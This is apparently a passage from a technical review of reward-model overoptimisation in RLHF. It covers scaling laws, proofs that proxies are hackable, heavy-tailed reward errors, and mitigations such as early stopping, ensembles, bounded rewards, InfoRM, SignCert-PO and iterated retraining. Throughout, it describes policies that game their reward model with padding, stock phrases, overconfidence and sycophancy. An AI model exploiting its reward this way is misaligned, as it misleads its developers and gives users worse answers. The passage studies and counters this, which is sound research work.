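Here α sets how much the policy gains per unit of d, and β sets how quickly exploitation erodes that gain. This β is unrelated to the KL weight in the training objective. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

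In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak is at log d = 3, so d = e³.

| d | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| e¹ ≈ 2.7 | 7 | 2.0 |
| e² ≈ 7.4 | 55 | 3.7 |
| e³ ≈ 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| e⁴ ≈ 55 | 3,000 | 0 |

At d = e⁴ the policy is no better than the SFT model, and beyond that it is worse. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL keeps about 85 per cent of the maximum gain, while continuing to four times the peak's KL keeps about 61 per cent. A developer who cannot measure the gold reward therefore loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late.

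With the same coefficients, the best-of-N formula peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but the experiment found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. KL is therefore useful for measuring optimisation within one method but poorly suited to comparing methods. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

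Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

A KL penalty raised the proxy reward that the policy reached at a given KL but did not improve the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. Its effect on gold reward was similar to that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not steer it towards better answers, so a developer who wants a higher peak gold reward has to improve the reward model.

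Unlike human annotators, the gold model also always gives the same response the same score. The data therefore contain no conflicting preferences, and the experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. If annotators prefer confident wrong answers, a gold reward trained on their choices will rise along with the proxy reward as the policy produces more of them.

DPO, which has no separate reward model, shows the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

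### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). Their exact upper bound is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

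where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt.

The best of n draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt. Even perfect use of the data can only pick the best of those candidates. A KL budget of K nats sets a similar limit, because it is enough to choose the best of roughly e^K samples. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget cannot raise the limit set by the data and leaves more room for exploitation.

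With p = 1 and enough KL, the ceiling is 4.45σ for 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ for 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by about 21 per cent.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much separating conflicting preferences lowers the ceiling. COOL RLHF's reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs. Suppose a developer splits that number evenly among eight conditions that share nothing, giving each 300,000. Each ceiling then falls from 5.55σ to 5.16σ, or by about 7 per cent. That seems a small loss in exchange for keeping incompatible standards separate, and it should be smaller for a conditional reward model, which can use all the pairs to learn what the conditions have in common.

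How far the ceiling falls depends on p and on how evenly the data divide. With p = 0.001, the even split lowers it by 13 per cent. With p = 1, a rare condition with 1,000 pairs would have a ceiling 30 per cent below that of the full dataset. Its useful KL budget would be 7.6 nats, compared with 13.3 for a condition with 300,000 pairs. A single KL limit for the whole policy could be reasonable on average but too loose for the rare condition, which may be the one that protects a minority.

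Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold reward that best-of-N could reach on new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, while a curve in √M explained 80.3 per cent.

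A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variance, so for that proxy the data hardly distinguish the proposed √(log M) law from its closest rival. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Under both curves, each further gain needs many times more data.

The experiment used best-of-N and reweighted stored samples to approximate the ideal result of KL-penalised training, but it did not train a policy. Real training can reach answers that never appear among 8,192 samples from the starting model, and a reward model is least reliable on those answers. The KL budgets in the formula also assume efficient selection, so they are not stopping points for PPO.

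### Limits in theory

Could a good enough reward model be safe to optimise without limit? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In symbols, a proxy is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward. They proved that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only other case is a reward that is the same for every policy.

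A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose three answers have true values of 3, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 2 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time has an average true value of 1.5 and an average score of 1.5. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true value of 1 and a score of 2. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the average score but lowers the average true value, even though the reward model ranks all three answers correctly. A chat model can move between policies like these because it assigns a probability to each answer.

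Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't help, because the same theorem applies. Considering only a finite list of policies does help, because a second theorem guarantees that some non-constant, unhackable proxy ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem to exclude lists in which every policy is a mixture of the same two. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a policy is in the finite case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developer's reward model is unhackable.

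These results show only that a harmful path exists, not that training will take it. They also rely on a definition that counts even a tiny loss of true reward as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues accept that it is arguably too strict and suggest later work on approximate versions. They advise limiting optimisation and checking the trained policy before anyone relies on it, which is sensible even for a reward model with very few errors.

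The protection a KL limit offers depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true value plus error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no real improvement in true value.

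Suppose the reward model overrates an SFT model's reply by more than x with probability 1/x². One reply in 10¹² is then overrated by more than a million. If a policy gives such replies once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves like the SFT model, its average reward rises by at least 100, while its KL from the SFT model stays below 0.002 nats. Users, and a developer who monitored only the KL, would see almost no change. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, an equally rare reply would be overrated by only about 7, and the same change in policy would raise the average reward by 0.0007.

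If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful in chat. For example, if the reward model overrates confident answers and those answers are more often wrong, its errors depend on quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of replies would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The extreme case did not appear in these models, though a sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about answers that occur once in a billion. A strictly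 bounded reward rules out the extreme case, but COOL RLHF's penalty on extreme scores does not strictly bound the reward.

### Warning signs without a gold reward

A real training run has no gold model, so a rising reward doesn't show whether the answers are improving. The usual training statistics don't show this either. Rafailov and colleagues found that among DPO-trained models of the same size, neither loss nor accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to answer quality.

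*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves a related result about attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. The same corrected reward model can improve one policy and damage another that starts from a different model. No test on stored answers can tell these cases apart, even if it includes the true reward of every answer, so developers have to look at what the trained policy writes.

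Their main experiment shows that a single measure can be very misleading. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token. The table compares runs without the penalty to runs with the penalty at its strongest setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
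| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered freely | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the length penalty a success. Confidence probably rose because shorter answers leave less room to express doubt and reward models already score confident answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together on the trained policy's answers.

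Developers can measure some of this exploitation with only a script and a fixed set of prompts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, which developers can plot against training steps. For stock phrases, *Antislop* (2025) lists the 120 words and 40 two-word and three-word phrases that a model most overuses compared with human writing. Using the SFT model's answers as the baseline instead would show which phrases training had added. In the run by Baldo and colleagues, "Okay" would have topped that list.

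To test confidence, developers need questions with known answers so they can check whether the policy's certainty rises faster than its accuracy. To test sycophancy, they can show the policy the same essay twice, once with the user saying they like it and once with the user saying they dislike it. *From Constitutions to Control* measures the difference between the policy's two ratings. A growing difference means that the user's opinion is having more influence on the ratings.

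The distribution of rewards can show signs of exploitation. If a few answers score far above the rest, or account for most of the rise in the average reward, developers should read them before training continues. This is also the most direct check for the heavy-tailed reward errors that a KL limit does not control.

Averages over all prompts can hide all of these signs. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias and found that it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled answers. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. With a conditional reward model, developers should also separate the results by condition. A policy that writes longer answers for nurses than for the public may be following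 its conditions correctly, but if it adds the same reassuring opening for both, it is probably exploiting a weakness that the reward model has under both conditions.

Any of these measures can change for a good reason. For example, longer answers to medical questions may contain warnings that the SFT model left out. To find out whether the answers improved, people have to compare answers from before and after the change without knowing which is which.

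## Limiting exploitation within one round

Until a round ends, developers have to work with the comparisons they already have. They can choose when to stop training, how to combine or reshape scores, and how much weight to give each update. They can also train a different kind of reward model on the same comparisons.

### Stopping early and setting a KL budget

The simplest remedy is to stop training while the answers are still improving. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger gold reward model compared each summary with one written by a person. The SFT model won 15.7 per cent of these comparisons. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the win rate peaked at 55.8 per cent, then fell to 21.0 per cent by the end of the run. Stopping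 at the peak would have kept nearly all of the gain and saved computing time.

Without a gold model, finding the peak requires blind human comparisons of answers from saved checkpoints. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 57 to 43 preference but not a 52 to 48 one. In practice, this limits the search to a handful of checkpoints.

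Developers can also choose the KL weight β before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows how to predict the gold reward of an ideally trained policy using only the SFT model's answers. Developers sample many answers to each prompt and weight each one by e^(r/β), where r is its proxy reward. The weighted average of a more trusted score then estimates the gold reward at that β. The same samples can be reused for any other β.

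Suppose 90 per cent of the SFT model's answers are ordinary, with proxy and gold rewards of 0. Another 9 per cent are good and score 1 on both. The last 1 per cent exploit the reward model, with a proxy reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of −1.

| β | Exploiting answers | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
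| 0.25 | 41% | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 1.47 | −0.89 |

Of these values, 0.5 is the best, and the proxy reward gives no hint of it.

In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues usually needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but more when β was small, because a few high-scoring answers then receive most of the weight. People cannot label that many answers, so the trusted score has to come from a model. The method also misses any exploit that the SFT model never produces. In training, PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward than the ideal for the same KL. Best-of-N came close to the ideal, but at the high end it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

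A KL penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation can also limit improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a KL penalty alone prevented overoptimisation only at a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final gold reward.

### Ensembles and worst-case scoring

Coste and colleagues wanted to use a weaker penalty, so they trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case scoring), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty weighting). The last two penalise an answer that only some of the models score highly.

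A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, and in one version the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-N, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30 per cent on clean labels and by up to 75 per cent on noisy ones. Worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting showed no overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, both conservative methods still needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

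Worst-case scoring is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this condition often fails. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on human preference data, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

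Diversity among reward models improved results in best-of-N summarisation. Single reward models led to an average win rate of 85.3 per cent over the SFT model. Using five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised it to 87.3 per cent, and using five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90 per cent.

But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the models shared. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

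### Three reward models with the same error

Suppose three reward models all learn the length bias from the earlier example, where answers ran from 50 to 400 words and the longer one usually won. The models then score three new answers on a common scale. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
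| Correct, 150 words | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Off topic, 150 words | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Padded, 900 words | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Using Model 1's score alone would select the off-topic answer. The other two models don't make the same mistake, so all three ways of combining the scores reject that answer. They select the padded answer instead, because each model overrates it by about 2.5 and their scores for it hardly differ.

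Each reward model's score is the sum of the true quality, an error shared by all the models, and an error specific to that model. Averaging the scores reduces only the model-specific error. If those errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, taking the lowest of three scores lowers the result by about 0.17 on average, far too little to offset a shared error of 2.5. Retraining with another seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, but it adds no comparison in which a 900-word answer loses to a concise one. The spread between the models' scores therefore measures the effect of the seed, not the accuracy of the scores.

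Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't help either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model, so any bias in that average remains. Optimisation may even make shared errors more prominent, because a policy penalised wherever the models disagree scores best with answers that they all overrate.

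Both early experiments fit this account. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the same gold model that later judged the answers, and the labels to flip were chosen at random, so the labels contained no human habit for the reward models to learn. The list habit is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. It may come from something that often accompanies lists, or from the text corpus that all the pretraining runs shared.

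Later results are less favourable to ensembles. On Pythia 1B summaries, Ono and colleagues got a final win rate of 6.1 per cent with three smaller reward models and uncertainty weighting, and 5.9 per cent with three full-size models, both well below ordinary training with one reward model. But on general instructions with another model, the ensemble did better than ordinary training (38.3 against 26.9 per cent).

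Ensembles also need memory for every model, and their scores need a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps scores near zero. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces memory use by giving one language model several small output layers, and it takes the lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. Neither method adds new information about long answers, and output layers on one model probably share more errors than separate models do.

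### Keeping each score in its useful range

When the reward has several components, each may track quality only up to some level. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training the policy until each component reaches that level, then holding it there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and tests it with a learned reward model. The researchers first train policies without a KL penalty and plot the proxy reward against a gold model to find where the gold reward peaks. In the actual training run, each component has a weight between −1 and 1 that adjusts automatically, much like the multiplier in Safe RLHF.

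If a helpfulness score stops tracking quality at 2.5, its weight is positive while the policy's average score is below 2.5. Above that level the weight falls and can turn negative, in which case the policy loses reward by raising the score further. The weights have to react quickly for this to work. The original method limits them with a smooth function (tanh), but the 2025 work found that this kept them high for too long after the policy had reached its target, and used a simple cut-off instead.

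The main drawback is the trial runs, which have to go past the peak and need a gold model. After them, a developer could stop a single-reward run at the peak, so the method makes most sense when several components peak at different times. The levels may also shift when the components train together. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a more general objection to adjustable multipliers, which is that their guarantees hold only for an average of the policies seen during training, and developers can't produce that average policy by averaging a large model's parameters. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only beyond the limit. It deals with safety limits, but the objection applies here too. With either adjustable multipliers or a fixed penalty, the limit applies to an average, which can hide answers that exploit the reward, as in Safe RLHF.

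*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit to a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward. The team reconstructs the reward by comparing the trained policy's answers with the original model's, then splits it into features. They identify suspect features using a small set of answers known to exploit the reward. One of their four repairs retrains the policy while capping those features' contribution to the reward, typically at 10 to 20 per cent of the original amount. The team reports much less hacking, with other capabilities within 3 per cent of the original model's. The method can only detect exploits that somebody has already recognised.

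### Bounding the reward

Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss and still be arbitrarily far from the gold reward, because widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses keeps lowering the loss. A difference between scores of 3 and 6 may mean very little, but the policy still trains on it.

One remedy is to replace the score r(y) with sigmoid(r(y) − r(y₀)), where y₀ is a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The reward is then the predicted probability that people prefer y to y₀. If r(y₀) is 0, raising r(y) from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. With β at 0.1, the increase from 3 to 6 multiplies an answer's odds by about ten trillion under the raw score, but by about 1.6 under the sigmoid. The reward stays between 0 and 1 for every answer the policy writes, which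 COOL RLHF's penalty on extreme scores does not guarantee.

Bounding the reward weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model but doesn't reverse it. The padded answer above still beats the correct one, with a reward of 0.95 against 0.88. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would double the padded answer's odds relative to the correct answer, whereas with the raw scores it would multiply them by 22,000. If the padded answer had deserved its higher score, bounding would have held back a real improvement just as much. Bounding doesn't help best-of-N, because the order of the answers stays the same.

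Bounding the reward this way requires one extra score per prompt, and it can fail silently with GRPO. The original algorithm divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two answers, bounded rewards of 0.993 and 0.998 then give advantages of −1 and 1, the same as raw scores of 5 and 6 would. Developers who bound the reward should use a variant such as Dr. GRPO, which leaves out that division.

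### Filtering what the reward model can use

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their model, InfoRM, first turns each answer into a compact, noisy code and then computes the score from the code alone. Its training loss is

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + c · KL(code ‖ standard normal)

with the KL term summed over both answers. Carrying any information about an answer in the code raises the second term, so the model keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough. This is called an information bottleneck.

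The bottleneck should remove features that don't predict people's choices. Length often does predict them, so the bottleneck could keep it, though policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained on an ordinary reward model. The bottleneck may also remove information about a concern that matters to a minority of annotators in a few comparisons, because that information barely improves the predictions overall.

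The researchers also noticed that answers that exploited the reward model had codes far from those of the SFT model's answers. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the SFT average relative to the usual spread in that direction. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, which applies to any change in wording, this one applies only to changes that affect the code, so the policy has more freedom to rephrase. The share of answers with extreme codes also serves as a warning sign during training, since it stayed low at first and rose sharply when hacking began. The same test was unreliable with an ordinary reward model.

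Miao and colleagues trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows how GPT-4 judged one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Helpfulness, wins (%) | Helpfulness, losses (%) | Harmlessness, wins (%) | Harmlessness, losses (%) |
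|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM alone | 62.1 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 37.8 |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | 64.8 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 27.1 |

On harmlessness prompts, the bottleneck alone lost to a plain KL penalty, and the researchers still saw some hacking. With the distance penalty added, it beat the KL penalty on both kinds of prompt, though narrowly on harmlessness. InfoRM also beat ensembles on all four models.

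These experiments had no gold reward. GPT-4 chose the winners and also labeled answers as hacked, using a list of known patterns, so an exploit that GPT-4 rates highly could have gone unnoticed. The distance penalty may also treat a good answer as an outlier if the SFT model never gave answers of that kind. Developers who use the penalty with a conditional reward model should probably measure the SFT average separately for each condition.

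### Weighting updates by their reliability

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and adjust the policy's updates. If an answer's advantage has the wrong sign, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign. For answer j the smallest such change is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

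where A_j is the advantage, h_j is the list of features that the final layer reads, and h̄ is the group's average of those features. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j.

For example, two answers might both score 1 above their group's average. The first has features at distance 2 from the average, so its Δ is 0.5. The second is at distance 10, so its Δ is 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first keeps 60 per cent of its advantage. The second gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less probable despite its high score. In each batch, the method sets ε so that a chosen share of answers gets a negative weight. This share was between 10 and 50 per cent in the experiments.

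The table gives final percentage win rates against reference answers. BSPO, the main method in the 2025 work on behaviour-supported regularisation, keeps the policy close to answers that could plausibly have come from the model that generated the comparison data.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
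| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty weighting | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO was best in two of these three settings, and BSPO was clearly best in the third. SignCert-PO's advantage over early stopping is modest, since ordinary training on Pythia 1B peaked at 55.8 per cent. However, SignCert-PO ended the run close to its own peak of 62.1 per cent. It barely increased the time per step, while AdvPO added about 45 per cent on Pythia 1B.

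These figures overstate how well every trained policy in the table performs, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. The benefit was also smaller with stronger models. With Qwen2.5 3B on summaries, SignCert-PO scored 91.2 per cent and Dr. GRPO 89.9, a difference within the variation between runs. With a KL weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

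A stable sign also doesn't prove that the reward model is right. If the reward model strongly overrates padding, a padded answer can have a large advantage and a large Δ. If all eight answers in a group are padded, the shared bonus cancels out and the update does nothing to discourage padding.

These results can't be ranked against InfoRM's because Ono and colleagues didn't test InfoRM, and Miao and colleagues used larger models, different data and a different judge. Both teams' methods beat uncertainty-weighted ensembles, but the ensembles were different too, so they can't serve as a shared baseline.

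### An order for trying them

Every method here has at least one setting that has to be chosen using a judgement from outside the reward model. It makes sense to arrange for that judgement first, then try the easier changes before those that require new reward models.

1. Start with a moderate KL penalty, save regular checkpoints and have people compare them blind. This needs a few hundred comparisons for each pair of checkpoints.
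2. Bound the reward if a few very high scores account for much of its rise. This needs a reference answer for each prompt and an algorithm that doesn't rescale the rewards within each group.
3. Try SignCert-PO if the best checkpoint comes early and the reward model is small or has little data. This needs several answers per prompt and access to the features behind the reward model's final layer, so a score from an outside service isn't enough.
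4. Use an information bottleneck with its distance penalty when the reward model is due for retraining anyway. This needs the original comparisons and a large sample of SFT answers.
5. Add an ensemble only if separately trained reward models disagree about the current policy's answers. This needs memory for several models, preferably from different pretraining runs. If they all give high scores to answers that people reject, skip this step and collect comparisons that show the error.
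6. Constrain the components separately if the reward has several and they stop being informative at different levels. This needs trial runs past each peak and a gold model to locate it, which makes it the most expensive option to set up.

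## Updating the reward model between rounds

By the end of a round, the policy's answers show where the reward model went wrong. Developers can then collect comparisons of those answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. They have to decide which answers to compare, how many old comparisons to keep, and which policy to start the next round from.

### COOL RLHF's fast and slow paths

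Cai and colleagues ran COOL RLHF for three rounds and updated the conditional reward model in two ways. In the first, which they call the fast path, they searched the policy's answers after each round for patterns that suggested reward hacking. For each pattern, they built 20 to 100 preference pairs from early and late answers in that round's PPO run and added them to the reward model's training data. If late answers have picked up a stock phrase, the early ones usually lack it, so the pair can test how the reward model treats the phrase.

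The slow path is meant to make the reward model reliable in general, especially on the high-scoring answers that training moves the policy towards. Professional annotators compare answers from the SFT model and from early and late PPO checkpoints. Because this takes time, each reward model trains on the labels available when its round starts, which may not include any comparisons of the newest policy's answers.

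The fast path can fix only a hack that somebody has noticed. On the slow path, annotators just choose the better answer, so their choices can correct errors that nobody has identified, but the correction may come a round late. A subtle hack that appears in round two could therefore last through round three.

The reward model stays frozen within a round. The policy starts from the SFT model and trains on about 200,000 prompts over about 400 updates, with a KL weight of 0.01. The developers then use validation data to pick the best checkpoints.

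### Repairing an overrated apology

Suppose the reward model overrates the opening "I'm sorry for any confusion." In the original comparisons, this phrase mostly appeared where the assistant was correcting a mistake, and the corrected answers usually won. Over one round, the share of answers that open with it rises from 2 to 60 per cent, although most of the users who receive these answers were not confused.

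The developers notice the phrase when they count common openings. They then collect early and late answers to the same prompts. The three invented cases below use the loan question, where the correct figure is £300.

| User's message | Without the apology | With the apology | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the interest | "It is £300." | "I'm sorry for any confusion. It is £300." | Without |
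| Asks for the interest | "It is £315." | "I'm sorry for any confusion. It is £300." | With |
| Says the assistant's earlier figure, £315, was wrong | "It is £300." | "I'm sorry for the confusion. It is £300." | With |

The first case belongs in the patch. The second shows why the developers can't mark every early answer as better: late answers have often improved in other ways, and such a patch would teach the reward model to penalise those improvements too. It is safer to delete the apology from a late answer and compare the two versions. The third case keeps the reward model from learning that apologies are always bad.

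Adding 50 pairs to 2.4 million can change the bonus for a phrase, because only pairs that differ in the phrase affect its bonus directly. Suppose the data contain 200 such pairs, otherwise evenly matched, and the answer with the apology won 120 of them. The Bradley-Terry bonus for the phrase is then log(120/80), or 0.41. Adding 50 pairs in which the apology loses changes it to log(120/130), or −0.08. If the data contained 2,000 such pairs with the same share of wins, the patch would lower the bonus only to 0.34. A small patch can therefore correct the bonus for a rare phrase but not a bias towards length, which differs in almost every pair. COOL RLHF's focal loss probably helps, since it gives full weight to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

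A patch can also overcorrect. With a KL weight of 0.01, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a phrase by about 150 for a leftover bonus of 0.05, and divides them by about 3,000 for a penalty of 0.08. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves in the same direction. Without enough examples like the third case, the policy could stop apologising even for its own mistakes.

If the reward model is conditional, the developers should spread the pairs in the patch over several conditions. If the pairs appear only under the mathematics prompt, the model might still overrate the apology in medical answers. The developers can check for this by testing the model on a few held-out pairs under a condition the patch didn't cover.

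The apology may also not be a hack, since some people like a sympathetic opening. Fifty unanimous labels from the developers could erase a preference that 40 per cent of users hold. Before writing the patch, the developers can show annotators the same answers with and without the apology. If almost nobody prefers the apology, they can write the patch. If annotators split and make the same choices again a few days later, the apology is a preference conflict and should be handled in the wording of a condition.

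Cai and colleagues write that 20 to 100 pairs are enough to largely prevent a hacking pattern, and they partly credit the online rounds for stable training. But they report no measurements of any hack before and after its patch, so their claim about hacking rests on the developers' experience. Their experiments test the conditional reward model and the critic's starting weights, but don't compare three rounds with one or the fast path with the slow path.

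### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effects of repeated rounds on a much smaller scale. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting weights and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated almost every set-up with eight random seeds.

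In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model, and it ended below zero. In the best set-up, later rounds avoided that collapse and brought the proxy and gold rewards closer together. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, and the average scores reflected only part of it. When the researchers compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round.

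Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample of old and new comparisons. The advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. The drawback is that the fourth reward model trains on four times as much data as the first.

Some of this improvement comes from having more data, since one round's 1,000 comparisons fall below the roughly 2,000 that proxy reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But the policies also improved when each reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, so it also matters which policy generated the answers. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's answers would have separated the two effects more clearly.

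The flattening after three rounds is roughly what the bound by Aouad and colleagues would predict. If every possible answer is a candidate and KL divergence does not limit the reward, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on gold reward by 4.5 per cent. The third thousand raises it by 2.4 per cent and the fourth by 1.7 per cent.

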